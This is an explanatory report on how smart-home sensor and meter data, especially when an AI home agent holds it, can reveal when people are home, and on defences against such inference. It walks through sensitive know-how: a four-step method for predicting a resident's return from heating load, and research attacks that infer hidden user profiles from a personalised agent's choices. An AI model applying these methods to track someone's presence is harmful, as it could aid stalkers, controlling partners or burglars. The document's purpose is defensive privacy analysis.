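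These accounts show that remote control and direct surveillance cause real harm, but not that abusers have worked out a partner's movements from temperature or electricity readings. Doing so would take little skill, since someone who already knows the household and has its app could tell from a jump in power use at six that a former partner had come home.

### Burglary and the sale of data

The studies described earlier show that a burglar could use sensor readings to infer when a home is empty, but they do not document a burglary committed this way. A burglar would first have to obtain the readings, and watching a street for unlit windows and uncollected post is easier. The risk would be greater if someone stole or bought data on many homes.

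Companies other than the electricity supplier now hold such data. In *Ohme knows when I'm in. Its "never sell" promise is out*, Pope (2026) describes what the maker of his car charger can collect. He plugs in most days, so five years of charging data amount to a record of when he is in and when he is away. The company's policy also lets it collect half-hourly readings for his whole house where they are available.

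Pope compared the company's privacy policy of 9 November 2026 with the previous version, from 2024. In the old policy, the company promised never to share or sell personal data to third parties for marketing. The new one omits this promise, which doesn't show that the company has sold any data or plans to. The new policy also lets the company keep data for "a reasonable period" instead of deleting it seven years after an account closes, and adds advisers in a sale of the company to the list of those who may receive it. Customers who trust the charger's maker today therefore have little way of knowing who will hold their data later.

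## What an AI agent adds when it holds the sensor data

The maker of a car charger holds one stream of readings about a home. A company that runs a home assistant can hold dozens, along with the household's calendars and spoken requests, and its software can act on them. Amazon, Google, Apple and Samsung publish documents about what their assistants collect and do. These documents are good evidence of what the companies allow themselves to do, but weaker evidence of what the software infers about a given home, because they rarely describe the methods or give error rates.

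### From a fixed rule to a household agent

Amazon's Echo speakers can run a simple occupancy classifier. According to Amazon's *How Do Alexa Occupancy Routines Work?*, a speaker detects people nearby from signals such as ultrasound, touch and voice. If it detects no one for about seven minutes, it can turn off the lights. The rule is the same in every home and doesn't use data from earlier days. Like a motion sensor, it can turn off the lights on someone who is sitting very still.

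A household agent differs from such a rule in several ways.

| | Fixed occupancy classifier | Household agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A few signals chosen in advance | Sensor readings, calendars, messages, location and conversation |
| Memory | The last few minutes, or a threshold | Habits learned over weeks or years |
| Output | "Occupied" or "empty" | An answer to whatever someone asks |
| Action | One set response | Anything its devices and services allow |

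Current products already have some of what the right-hand column lists. Alexa's Hunches feature uses the state of smart-home devices, people's interactions with Alexa and other signals such as location, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Alexa may receive a new thermostat setting even when someone changes it by hand. Hunches is on by default. According to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*, Alexa can adjust lights and other devices by itself when the user is away or asleep.

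Google's privacy pages for Nest devices list what a thermostat collects: temperature, humidity, motion and light, manual changes, and when the heating starts and stops. Google saves such readings from its home devices, along with what it derives from them, such as sleep information. Gemini for Home, its newer assistant, also uses device status, automations, and the names of rooms and household members.

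### Joining readings with calendars and messages

A calendar, like a carbon dioxide sensor, could show whether the resident in the invented morning went out at 07:48 or went back to bed. Suppose the readings alone make both equally likely, and the calendar shows a dental appointment at 08:30. If such entries appear on 30% of the mornings when the resident goes out and 2% of the mornings when they stay in, the odds that the resident went out are 15 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

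The calendar also gives the reason for an absence and can show a trip, such as a week in Lisbon, before it begins. No number of sensor readings could provide this information. The reason matters more if the absence is for an appointment at a cancer clinic. Calendars can be wrong because people forget to delete cancelled plans, but the agent can then use the sensor data to correct them.

Apple gives the clearest documentation of combining home data with calendars and other personal data. Its Adaptive Temperature feature, introduced with iOS 26, adjusts a thermostat when the first person arrives or the last one leaves. An optional feature, Predict Arrival, uses "daily routines, Apple Maps, Calendar and more" to warm or cool the home before someone arrives, according to Apple's *Manage Activity History logging for Adaptive Temperature in the Home app*. Apple says it doesn't receive the home's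 state or the activity history log. Amazon uses calendars and emails to personalise Alexa, but its FAQs don't list them among the signals for Alexa's Hunches feature.

Joining sources also makes it harder to control what information leaves the home. An agent might tell a cleaner that Friday morning suits best because everyone will be out, and tell a courier that someone is usually back by six. Each answer reveals little, but a person who learns both can work out how long the home will be empty on Friday. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, June 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents that work with data, calls this compositional leakage. It found that compositional leakage and inference across sessions were the two risks least protected against. The survey covers databases, documents, agent memory and messages between agents rather than home sensors, so it only suggests a parallel.

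### Keeping an inference after deleting the readings

A year of half-hourly readings contains 17,520 numbers. An agent can condense them into one sentence, such as "out on weekdays from 07:50 to 17:45", which is more useful to a burglar than the readings. If the company then deletes the readings but keeps the sentence, it still has nearly all of the sensitive information.

Amazon's FAQs describe something close to this. Customers can have Alexa's history for other companies' smart-home devices deleted automatically after three or 18 months. Even then, Amazon may keep aggregated information about how they use a device over time. It gives two examples, that a thermostat is usually turned down at night and that a light is often on in the evening, and both are routines as this reference uses the word. Amazon may also keep systems it trained on the data, and device makers may keep their own records.

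Google's activity controls leave a different gap, because turning them off has no effect on data from people using a Nest thermostat directly. Google keeps those data until the customer deletes the account. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, it keeps requests to the assistant for 18 months by default and uses them to train AI models, but users can delete them or turn this history off. Someone who clears the assistant's history therefore deletes their requests but not the record of when they adjusted the heating.

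Keeping only the inference can also preserve an error. If an agent mistakes a washing machine on a timer for a person, the sensor readings can reveal the mistake because the machine starts at exactly the same minute each day. Once the company has deleted those readings, nobody can check the inference.

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that an agent's memory creates a duty to delete or revoke what it has stored, and that no control in their survey yet fulfills that duty. An agent may have copied one fact into several summaries, and finding every copy is much harder than deleting a row from a table.

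### Answering anyone who can ask

An agent can tell a relative in one sentence when someone came home last night, which used to require finding the right app and reading a chart. In release notes reproduced in Droid Life's *Gemini for Home Becomes Ultimate Pet Spy* (2026), Google announced that users could ask aloud for a summary of the day or about a particular past event. That feature relies largely on cameras, but an agent could answer many of the same questions from door contacts and thermostat logs.

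By default, Google lets household members search video history by voice only if its assistant recognises their voice, but the customer can allow others to do so. Everyone in the home, including children and guests, can otherwise use the assistant. Amazon warns that anyone using the household's devices may be able to access notes people ask Alexa to remember. Amazon's *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* adds that anyone speaking to Alexa can operate the products connected to it.

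Some features show presence without anyone asking. Relatives or contacts whom a household allows to "drop in" through an Echo can see whether someone has recently been near it, based on interactions with the device and, on an Echo Show, motion sensors. Amazon also offers a device history covering the last 30 days, which it presents as a way to understand "how your connected smart home devices are used by members of your household".

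A spoken answer can also hide how weak the evidence is. A careful reader of a chart of the morning would see a long gap after 07:48 and realize that the resident might be asleep. If an agent replies "she left at ten to eight", the listener can't easily tell that she might still be home.

### Heating that starts before each return

An agent's actions depend on what it has inferred, so they can reveal a routine to someone who has no access to its data. Suppose a heat pump draws 2 kW and takes 90 minutes to warm a flat from 17°C to 20°C. If the agent starts it 90 minutes before it expects the resident home, someone who sees the 2 kW rise in the flat's electricity use can estimate when the resident will return.

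| Day | In the calendar | Heating starts | Resident returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Nothing after work | 16:15 | 17:45 |
| Tuesday | Nothing after work | 16:15 | 17:45 |
| Wednesday | Evening class | 18:45 | 20:15 |
| Thursday | Nothing after work | 16:15 | 17:45 |
| Friday | Weekend away | Not at all | Sunday |

An observer who can see only the flat's electricity use could exploit this as follows:

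1. **Find the heating.** A 2 kW load that runs for 90 minutes is easy to see in half-hourly readings.
2. **Measure the lead time.** On most days, lights and a kettle come on about 90 minutes after the heating starts.
3. **Predict the return.** When the heating starts, the observer adds 90 minutes.
4. **Notice when it doesn't start.** By 16:45 on Friday, the observer can tell that the resident probably won't be back by 17:45.

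The agent's heating schedule reveals its current prediction of when the resident will be home, which uses the calendar. On Wednesday the observer learns that the resident will be late without seeing the entry for the evening class. An ordinary timer would start the heating at 16:15 every day and reveal only when the household usually expects to need it.

The method has limits. The lead time changes with the weather, and on a mild day the heating may not run at all. A gas boiler barely shows in electricity data. A supplier that receives readings the next day learns the pattern but can't tell whether the home is empty now. But someone who can still open the thermostat's app, such as a former partner, could tell immediately.

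Apple's log shows that the companies have considered part of this problem. The log may record that the home's state changed because someone is expected, but it doesn't identify the person. Apple also doesn't share anyone's location with the thermostat, though the thermostat still receives an instruction timed around the expected arrival. 9to5Mac reported that the first thermostat to support the feature came out some time after iOS 26, so researchers have had little chance to study it in real homes.

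Commands can carry the same information more directly. Amazon told device makers in *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020) that Alexa could turn on a device's energy-saving mode when it inferred that nobody was home, and turn the mode off when it inferred that somebody was. A maker that logs these commands gets a record of when Alexa inferred that the home was empty, without running its own classifier.

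The best evidence that outsiders can infer a user's private traits from an agent's choices comes from a different setting. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that had built up private profiles of their users. The attacker could send only ordinary requests and could not see the profiles or the records behind them. For example, if an agent chose a vegetarian restaurant when asked to pick one, the attacker repeated the request, then asked for catering without mentioning diet. The attacker concluded that the user was vegetarian only if later choices supported this and none contradicted it.

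Li and colleagues scored the recovered claims by F1. Their attack reached 0.619 over almost 49,000 tests, while the best of seven existing attacks reached 0.100. On three commercial memory services, including ones from Google and Amazon, their attack averaged 0.500 with at most three requests, compared with 0.180 for the best rival attack. The test on commercial services covered only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had confirmed that the service retained all of them.

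This study used benchmark or synthetic user histories, not home sensor data. Its attacker could also choose each request, whereas someone watching a heating system has to wait for whatever it does next. In a subset of the tests, choosing requests based on earlier answers gave an F1 of 0.651, compared with 0.281 for a fixed sequence of about the same length. The lower score is probably the better guide to how well a passive observer would do, although heating gives that observer a new data point every day.

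In Li and colleagues' tests, two defences that checked each answer separately still left the attack with about 65% and 90% of its undefended success after 16 follow-up requests. A third, which withheld choices that personalisation had changed, reduced the average F1 to 0.187 but made the agents less useful. Heating involves the same conflict between privacy and usefulness, because a system that starts at 16:15 every day hides the evening class but warms an empty flat for two and a half hours on class days.

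### Judging whether something is wrong

An agent that acts on its own has to distinguish an unusual day from a dangerous one. In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on this distinction. Unlike Li and colleagues, they used the states of home devices and sensors. Each of the benchmark's 4,400 samples is either a snapshot or a sequence. A snapshot gives the states or readings of 62 devices at one moment, and might show a door unlocked while everyone is away. A sequence lists between 20 and 4,732 changes over time, and might include a kitchen tap left running.

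Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, judged 66.1% of the snapshots and 57.8% of the sequences correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Zou and colleagues also found that models that detected a problem often misidentified its cause.

The data are less natural than data from a real home. Some normal samples came from recorded homes and others from GPT-5, and the researchers created the anomalies by editing normal samples or inserting prepared fragments. Real faults might be easier or harder for a model to detect. Zou and colleagues didn't test the models released in late 2026, which may do much better. Their results are a good reason not to give a 2025 model control of a lock or a heater without checks, but they don't show how a current agent would perform.

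### Which inferences people accept

People don't object to every inference about themselves. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories (*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, May 2026). Each participant rated about 12 inferences, half of them self-selected and half selected by the software as sensitive. Average comfort across the 215 inferences was 3.97 out of 5, and participants were more often curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

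Accuracy didn't guarantee acceptance. Of the 166 inferences that participants considered accurate, 23 were ones they saw little use in the system knowing. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. It also depended on who would use the inference:

| Who would use the inference | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
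| Advertisers | 2.58 |
| Third parties that take actions for the user | 2.34 |

These results come from chats, so they too only suggest a parallel. The participants had typed the words themselves, and most used such models daily, whereas a thermostat can collect data on a lodger who has entered nothing. Few people expect humidity readings to show when they shower, so if surprise matters as much in homes as it did in this study, comfort could be lower there. The low score for third parties that take actions is relevant to agents that order goods or book services, although participants may have been reacting to unfamiliar companies more than to the actions.

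Google's rules partly match these preferences. The company doesn't use home sensor readings to personalise advertising, but it may promote an energy-saving programme to a customer based on their thermostat use or temperature readings.

### What households gain

Learning when people are out can save a good deal of energy. In 2018, researchers simulated heating in 3,476 Irish homes, using Becker and Kleiminger's hidden Markov model to infer occupancy from half-hourly electricity readings. Heating according to occupancy used over 9% less heating energy on average than keeping the home at 20°C all the time, and 14% less for employed people living alone. A 9% saving is 1,080 kWh a year for a home that uses 12,000 kWh for heating.

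Many households would save less, because they already turn the heating down when they go out. The simulated controller was also given the exact times people would return, which a real one has to predict, and the researchers had no record of when these homes were actually occupied. But earlier work had found that predictions with over 80% accuracy came close to the ideal with little loss of comfort. The simulation also shows that a simple model and coarse data are enough for much of the benefit. An agent would mainly add better predictions on irregular days, when the way it runs the heating also reveals most about the household.

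Monitoring may matter more to older people who live alone. Samsung (2026) extended its Family Care service in April. When a caregiver phones, the screen shows the times of the person's first and latest activity that day. The caregiver also gets an alert if the service detects no activity in the home for a set period, and can then send a robot vacuum with a camera to look around. The service tracks changes in activity from week to week, and The Next Web's *Samsung turns its smart home into a remote care system* (2026) describes this as screening for cognitive decline.

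Samsung gives no figures for falls found or hospital stays avoided, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Suppose someone falls at seven in the morning and can't get up. A relative who phones every evening at six would discover this after 11 hours, while an alert sent if the home is still quiet at 10:30 would prompt a call after three and a half. If one ordinary morning in 50 is quiet until 10:30, the relative would get about seven false alarms a year. Seven unnecessary phone calls are a small burden, but sending a camera into the bedroom each time would be a larger one.

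Knowing when someone is first active each day can reassure a worried daughter, but a controlling relative would want the same information. Whether the monitoring helps or harms the person depends largely on whether they agreed to it and can stop it.

### Ordinary privacy risk or a safety matter

One view is that all of this is ordinary privacy risk under existing law. The GDPR already covers routines inferred from meter readings. The clearest documented harm from coarse data, in Sacramento, did not require AI, and a court applied an ordinary state statute to it. On this view, calling it a safety risk gives regulators no new power and distracts from companies' existing duties.

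The opposing position holds that capable agents make inferring occupancy and routines a safety matter, for three reasons. Agents can do this for millions of homes, when each home once required a specialist. They can act on a wrong inference before anyone checks it. They also give whoever controls them power over the other residents. Evidence could support or undermine the claims behind each position.

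| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law covers the risk | Rules that reach inferences and protect everyone in the home | The GDPR covers inferences but exempts purely household use; the Californian statute binds only publicly owned utilities |
| The law works in practice | Prompt enforcement and reliable deletion from memory | Sacramento's data sharing lasted about a decade; Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that meets the duty to delete |
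| Agents add dangerous scale | Misuse across many homes that was impractical before | EDF analyses 3.6 million homes with consent and without an agent; the work described here documents no mass misuse by agents |
| Wrong actions cause harm | Injuries or losses traced to an agent's decision | SmartBench found weak judgement in older models but did not measure harm |
| Agents give power over residents | Cases of control based on an agent's inferences | Documented cases involve cameras and remote control |

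The law protects people less in practice than its text suggests. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that current privacy frameworks fail to deal with inference, aggregation and autonomous agents. They examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that less than 8% addressed these risks. This is good evidence that researchers have neglected the risks, but it doesn't settle whether the problem should be called privacy. Mireshghallah and Li call it that, while noting that the harms extend into security, and the remedies they propose include changes to privacy policy.

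The Next Web reports that SmartThings has 500 million users. If all of them had an automatic action that went seriously wrong once in a million user-days, there would be about 500 serious failures a day. But rare thermostat faults would also add up at that scale, and ordinary product-safety rules deal with those. Agents warrant separate concern only if they fail in ways that such rules miss, for example by turning off the heating for a frail person because a calendar wrongly showed them as away. That failure is possible with existing features, but how often it happens is unknown.

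The companies' own documents best support the claim about power over residents. When one person acknowledges Google's disclosures about Gemini for Home, the acknowledgement applies to all current and future users in the home, and Google leaves it to that person to discuss the disclosures with the others. In Apple's system, only the owner or a resident with editing rights can turn off Adaptive Temperature or its log. Guests and residents without those rights can stop their own phones from sharing their location, but the thermostat will still respond to everyone else's movements. These rules show who could misuse an agent, but not how many people do. The earlier evidence from domestic workers suggests that people with the least control over the devices may also find it hardest to object.

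## Ways to limit what can be inferred

A homeowner can install a battery behind the electricity meter, but a lodger usually can't, and only the supplier or the meter's maker can change what the meter sends. The table shows who can apply each protection, whom it keeps from learning the household's routine, and its main drawback.

| Protection | Who applies it | Whom it protects against | Main cost |
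|---|---|---|---|
| Battery behind the meter | Homeowner | The supplier and anyone who gets its data | The battery and the energy it wastes |
| Controlled water heater | Homeowner with an electric tank | The supplier and anyone who gets its data | New controls and tracking of residents' phones |
| Coarser readings | Supplier, sometimes at the customer's request | Anyone who receives only the coarser data | Less detailed advice and pricing |
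| Added noise | Meter maker or supplier | Anyone who receives only the noisy data | Less accurate data |
| Combining homes | Supplier or an intermediary | Anyone who receives only group figures | No data on individual homes |
| Local processing | Householder or the agent's maker | Cloud companies | A weaker, slower model |
| Deletion and access rules | The agent's maker and the account owner | Other residents, employers and later holders of the data | An agent that remembers and tells less |

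Only the access rules do anything about a person in the home who can open the thermostat's app.

### Flattening the load with a battery

A battery between the meter and the appliances changes the load itself, so the meter's readings remain true. If d(t) is the home's demand and b(t) is the power going into the battery (negative when it discharges), the meter records

$$u(t) = d(t) + b(t)$$

A controller holds the reading at a constant target K by setting b(t) to K − d(t). The battery supplies the difference when a kettle pushes demand above the target, and charges when demand falls below it.

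McLaughlin, McDaniel and Aiello (2011), in *Protecting Consumer Privacy from Electric Load Monitoring*, used data from four American homes to simulate a 6 kWh battery, costing about $1,000, that holds metered demand at a steady target. Their controller raises the target when charge runs low so that the battery can recharge, and lowers it to just below current demand when the battery is full so that the battery slowly empties. The homes produced thousands of matching rises and falls in power a day, but with the battery only 1.1 to 5.9 a day remained usable for identifying appliances.

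Hiding an evening at home takes far more storage than hiding a kettle. The kettle in the invented morning used less than 0.14 kWh. A home that draws 2 kW for six hours in the evening and 300 W the rest of the day averages 725 W. A battery would have to supply about 7.7 kWh to hold the meter at that average all evening. A 6 kWh battery would be empty after 4.7 hours, and the meter would then record at least the full 2 kW. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that longer trends still reveal whether people are likely to be home.

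In *Combined Heat and Privacy*, Chen, Irwin and colleagues tested a threshold algorithm on one day of readings from one home. It detected occupancy with an MCC of 0.78 from the original readings and still reached 0.74 after a 6 kWh battery had flattened them. They estimated that the battery would cost $708 a year, about half of an average American electricity bill, and that storage would lose at least 20% of the energy. Batteries have become cheaper since 2014, and a household that already has one for its solar panels would mainly need new software.

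### Making an empty home look occupied

An electric water heater can shift more energy than that battery, because it already stores energy as heat. A 4.5 kW heater that runs for three hours a day uses 13.5 kWh. Running it while people are out raises the readings then, which makes the home look occupied all the time, but it can't lower the readings while people are in because it can't turn the heat back into electricity.

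Chen, Kalra and colleagues, in *Preventing Occupancy Detection From Smart Meters*, simulated a controller that works in three steps:

1. Estimate how soon the household will next use a lot of hot water, and so how much energy the heater has to use before then.
2. Vary the heater's power to fill dips in the home's demand up to a low, steady level.
3. While everyone is out, make the heater imitate bursts of electricity use that the home produced at about the same time on earlier days, with small random changes so that none repeats exactly.

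With a standard 50-gallon (189-litre) tank, the MCC of three detection methods fell as follows.

| Detection method | MCC before | MCC with the controlled heater |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.44 | 0.045 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.51 | 0.081 |
| Support vector machine | About 0.38 | 0.259 |

The first two scores are close to guessing, and the simulated tank never ran out of hot water. But the data came from a single home, and the method needs an electric tank, which only 38% of American homes had at the time. The controller also has to detect when everyone is out. It does this by tracking the residents' phones, which creates a more precise record of their movements than the one the method is meant to hide.

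Using a water heater's power draw to hide an empty home fails during long absences. Once all the water is hot, the heater can't draw any more power, and the home's low readings become visible. The method therefore hides a working day more easily than a fortnight's holiday, although knowing about the holiday would probably be more useful to a burglar.

*RepEL* (Bovornkeeratiroj, Iyengar and colleagues) uses a battery to change when appliance use appears on the meter. When someone starts a washing machine, the battery powers it, so the meter doesn't record it. Later the battery charges in the same pattern, which looks like a washing machine on the meter. On average, these copies appeared 19 hours after the real use. An energy adviser can still see how much electricity each appliance uses, but not when the household uses the appliance.

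In a simulation of 19 Texan homes, a 13.5 kWh battery fully hid more than 90% of appliance runs in nearly two-thirds of the homes. In four Swiss homes with occupancy records, the Matthews correlation coefficient for detecting presence was between 0.03 and 0.11 in three homes and 0.33 in the fourth, where people were home so much that the battery had few unoccupied hours to fill.

Those low scores are weaker evidence than they look because Bovornkeeratiroj and colleagues tested RepEL against the 2013 threshold algorithm. Becker and Kleiminger found that this algorithm had an MCC of only 0.17 on unprotected homes from the same Swiss dataset, although they used half-hourly readings, so the comparison is rough. Only a stronger attack could show how much RepEL hides. RepEL also leaves the number of washing machine runs unchanged, which is a clue to how many people live in the home. If a household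 pays more for electricity in the evening, its battery could draw power at the higher rate to imitate a tumble dryer.

### Changing the readings

Someone who can't change the load may still be able to alter the data, most simply by lengthening the interval between readings. Hourly readings reveal a household's size almost as well as 15-minute readings do, but daily readings hide when people leave for work. Longer intervals protect only against people who never receive the finer readings, which the meter may still store.

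Another approach is to add noise designed to mislead a particular classifier. In *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning*, Yilmaz and Siraj (2020) trained a neural network to detect occupancy from the Swiss one-second readings. They then calculated whether raising or lowering each reading would increase the network's error, and changed the reading slightly in that direction. To keep bills correct, they subtracted an amount from one reading and added the same amount to the next.

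The effect was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen occupied moment a higher score than a randomly chosen empty one. Guessing gives 0.5. In four homes in summer, the AUC fell from 0.84–0.99 to 0.48–0.57. The change to each reading could be tiny, about a quarter of a watt in one example. In one home where somebody was nearly always in, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell from 0.93 to 0.04, although accuracy fell only from 99% to 92%.

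A quarter of a watt is too little to hide the power used to cook dinner, so the noise must work by exploiting a weakness in that network. Yilmaz and Siraj calculated the noise with full access to the network and did not retrain the network afterwards. They expect the noise to mislead other models too, but left that test for later. Even more simply, an attacker can remove the noise completely by averaging each pair of readings, because each subtraction cancels out with the addition that follows. A 15-minute reading therefore contains none of the noise, and the methods described earlier can infer occupancy from much coarser data than one-second readings.

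### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the published data, however they analyse it. Let M be a procedure that adds random noise to a reading. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two readings x and x′ that the household wants to keep indistinguishable and any set S of possible outputs,

$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S]$$

A smaller privacy parameter ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, no output is more than e (about 2.7) times as likely under one reading as under the other. An attacker who starts out thinking that a kettle is equally likely to be on or off can be at most 73% sure after seeing one noisy reading.

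The usual way to achieve this is to draw noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that the reading can change, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. If one reading can change by 2 kW and ε is 1, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{2\ \text{kW}}{1} \approx 2.8\ \text{kW}$$

This noise obscures a single home's demand, since a kettle adds 2 kW and the whole home may average less than 1 kW. But if 10,000 homes each add their own noise, most of it cancels out in their mean, leaving a standard deviation of 2.8 kW/√10,000, or about 28 W. A grid operator can therefore still estimate average demand quite well. Billing is harder, because each bill has to be right for one home.

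Each additional reading weakens the privacy guarantee because it gives the attacker another independent clue. The values of ε add up, so 48 half-hourly readings with ε = 1 each have a total ε of 48 for the day, which is almost no protection. By averaging the 7 p.m. readings from 100 days, an attacker can reduce the noise from 2.8 kW to 280 W, low enough to reveal an evening routine that adds 1 kW.

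The meter could add more noise to compensate. To keep the total ε for one day at 1, each reading would need ε = 1/48, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 136 kW. Even the mean of 10,000 homes would then be off by about 1.4 kW, more than a typical home uses. Publishing fewer readings, or only group figures, usually works better.

To keep the exact readings from the supplier, the meter must add the noise before sending them. Noise added by the supplier protects only against companies that receive the noisy copy and thieves who steal it.

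### Noise that some companies can allow for

*A Unified Privacy-Preserving Framework for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (Xiao, Alduaij and Weng, 2026) describes a scheme intended to preserve appliance monitoring for authorised companies. The supplier adds Gaussian noise to a home's total power and gives these companies the variance of the noise as a "key". A factorial hidden Markov model with the key adds that variance to its own, which allows for readings further from the appliances' typical powers. A neural network takes the noise level as an extra input and is trained to use it.

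They tested both kinds of model on one-minute readings over ten days. The table gives the average F1 for whether appliances were on.

| Standard deviation of the noise | F1 with the key | F1 without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 200 W | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 500 W | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 W | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 1,500 W | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The key is hard to keep secret because it gives only the typical size of the noise, which an attacker can estimate from the readings. At night a home's load often changes little, so nearly all the variation in the readings is noise. An hour of one-minute readings would give the noise's standard deviation to within about 10%. The models that Xiao and colleagues tested without the key did not make this estimate, since they were standard versions that made no allowance for noise. The score of 0.78 is therefore probably a better guide than 0.41 to what a prepared attacker could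 achieve.

Their formal guarantee is also weak over time. It allows a 1% probability of failure for each reading, and these probabilities add up under their rule for combining readings. After 100 readings, or less than two hours, the total reaches 100%, so the guarantee no longer ensures any privacy.

### Attackers who retrain

The water-heater study contains some evidence that an attacker who trains on protected data can use the masking itself to infer occupancy. One of its classifiers, k-nearest neighbours, labels each moment by finding the most similar moment in its training data. It did better with 80- and 100-gallon tanks than with a 50-gallon one. The larger tanks let the heater draw so much power in an empty home that the classifier learned to treat high use as a sign that everyone was out. It could only have learned this from masked readings with occupancy labels.

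A mask can itself reveal occupancy if it differs from the household's actual behavior. An attacker could learn to recognize the difference by retraining a detector on masked data labeled with true occupancy, though few outsiders would have those labels. Of these methods, only differential privacy has a guarantee that covers such an attacker, and it lasts only until the readings use up the privacy budget. For the others, a low detection score mainly shows that the attacks in the test failed.

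### Combining homes

A supplier that needs to know the demand on a street can collect one total for all the homes there. Cryptographic methods let the meters calculate this total without revealing any single reading, so nobody has to trust an intermediary. The supplier can't use the total to advise a particular customer or find a faulty meter. The protection depends on how many homes the total covers.

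A British industry body, the Energy Networks Association, concluded that two homes were enough. Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues (2017), in *Two Is Not Enough*, tested this as a game:

1. The attacker picks two households whose readings they know.
2. A referee secretly chooses one of the two and adds its readings to those of other homes.
3. The attacker sees only the total and guesses which household it includes.

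In one study of 15-minute readings from more than 700 households, an average attacker could tell with over 80% probability which household was included in the summed readings of two homes. With 20 homes, the attacker was still right three times in four, a 50% advantage on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is always being right. Single appliances with high power use remained detectable in groups of up to ten homes.

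The attacker in the game has exact readings for both households, which a stranger would rarely have. Buescher and colleagues point out that a supplier may come close to this, because it has past readings and bills. The results are averages, so a household with unusual habits would be easier to find.

A large group protects households less when the record is long. Suppose two households' readings differ by 500 W each time, and each of the other 19 homes in the group varies independently by 500 W. From one reading, an attacker would choose the right household of the two only 55% of the time. From a day of 15-minute readings (96 in total), this rises to 87% if the variation is also independent between readings. Consecutive readings are correlated in practice, so the gain would be smaller.

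*Membership Inference Attacks on Aggregated Time Series with Linear Programming* reports the same pattern for a different attack, which tries to determine whether a particular target's data is included in a total. The attack works much better when the published series is longer. Suppose an attacker knows that four homes used 300, 400, 500 and 600 W, and that a total of 900 W covers two of them. The two could be the first and last or the middle two. A second total, for another half-hour, will usually show which pair it is.

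Microaggregation sorts similar homes into small groups and replaces each home's readings with its group's average, which keeps more detail than publishing one total for a street. If each group has at least k homes, every published record is shared by at least k homes, a property known as k-anonymity. The averages remain useful for forecasting total demand.

Averaging readings across a group of similar homes can still reveal their routines. Radovanovic, Delgado Fernandez and colleagues, in *Inferring the Hidden* (2025), examined the risk that an attacker infers which group a household belongs to. If the five households in a group all leave at eight and return at six, their average shows an empty home between those hours. An attacker who places a household in that group learns when that home is empty without separating its readings from the others'. Groups of dissimilar homes would hide this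 better, but their averages would describe each home less well.

### Keeping the data on local hardware

None of these methods stops a household agent that reads the home's own sensors from learning a routine. Running the agent locally at least keeps the readings from the company that makes it. The tests with smart-home logs showed that fairly small models can already label activities on hardware a household could own.

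Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*, measured the drawbacks of using a local model in a related setting. Their system, OpenMeter, answers staff questions about industrial meter readings. One agent plans the work, another writes database queries and a third explains the results. The queries run in an environment that can't change the data or connect to a network.

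OpenMeter retrieved the right data for 42.4% of the test questions when running a 9-billion-parameter model on one workstation graphics card. A 397-billion-parameter model in the cloud reached 54.7% with a simpler, single-agent design. The local version took about three minutes per question, and the cloud version took about half a minute. The test had only 49 questions, all about one company's meters, so the size of the gap may not carry over to homes.

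OpenMeter avoids sending readings to an outside AI company but, by design, makes them easier for the operator's own staff to use, since they no longer need to write database queries. This is mostly harmless for industrial meters. In a home, the same design would protect residents from the vendor but not from each other. A controlling partner can question a local agent as easily as a cloud one, and the vendor would have no record of it.

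### Passing on only "occupied" or "empty"

An agent can also send other services a conclusion instead of the sensor readings. For example, a heating controller needs only "occupied" or "empty" to determine whether to heat the home, not the carbon dioxide level in a bedroom. The agent's maker would have to build this in, and the receiving service could do only the job that the conclusion supports.

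A single answer about occupancy reveals little, but a month of stored half-hourly answers would show when the household leaves and returns, probably more accurately than a burglar could infer from the meter. The receiving device should therefore discard each answer after acting on it. Where possible, the agent should send a command such as "18°C" without the reason for it, although the timing of the heating can still reveal an expected return.

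Suppliers could apply the same principle to bills. *Combined Heat and Privacy* describes cryptographic methods that let a supplier check a bill based on time-varying prices without receiving the underlying readings. Chen and colleagues doubt that suppliers will adopt these methods, because they would have to update millions of installed meters and they value the readings.

### Deleting inferences and limiting who can ask

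Deletion has to cover an agent's inferences as well as the sensor readings, so the agent needs to record which readings each inference came from. When a resident deletes last winter's readings, the agent can then delete every inference that depends on them or recompute it from the remaining readings. An expiry date on each inference would also stop the agent from acting on a resident's old work hours after they have left the job.

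The agent would become less useful for a few weeks while it relearned the household's habits. The method would also miss copies that the agent had already sent to other services, and anything a model had learned during training. A search found no published test of such a system in a home.

Meter and carbon dioxide readings combine everyone in the home, so an agent can't give a lodger control over only the lodger's share. It can still control which questions it answers. Reasonable defaults would be to refuse questions about when another adult came home unless that person has agreed, to show each person in the home who has asked about them, and to cut off a former partner's access as soon as they move out. For a nanny or carer, the employer could turn off sensors in the worker's bedroom and delete the worker's data when the job ends.

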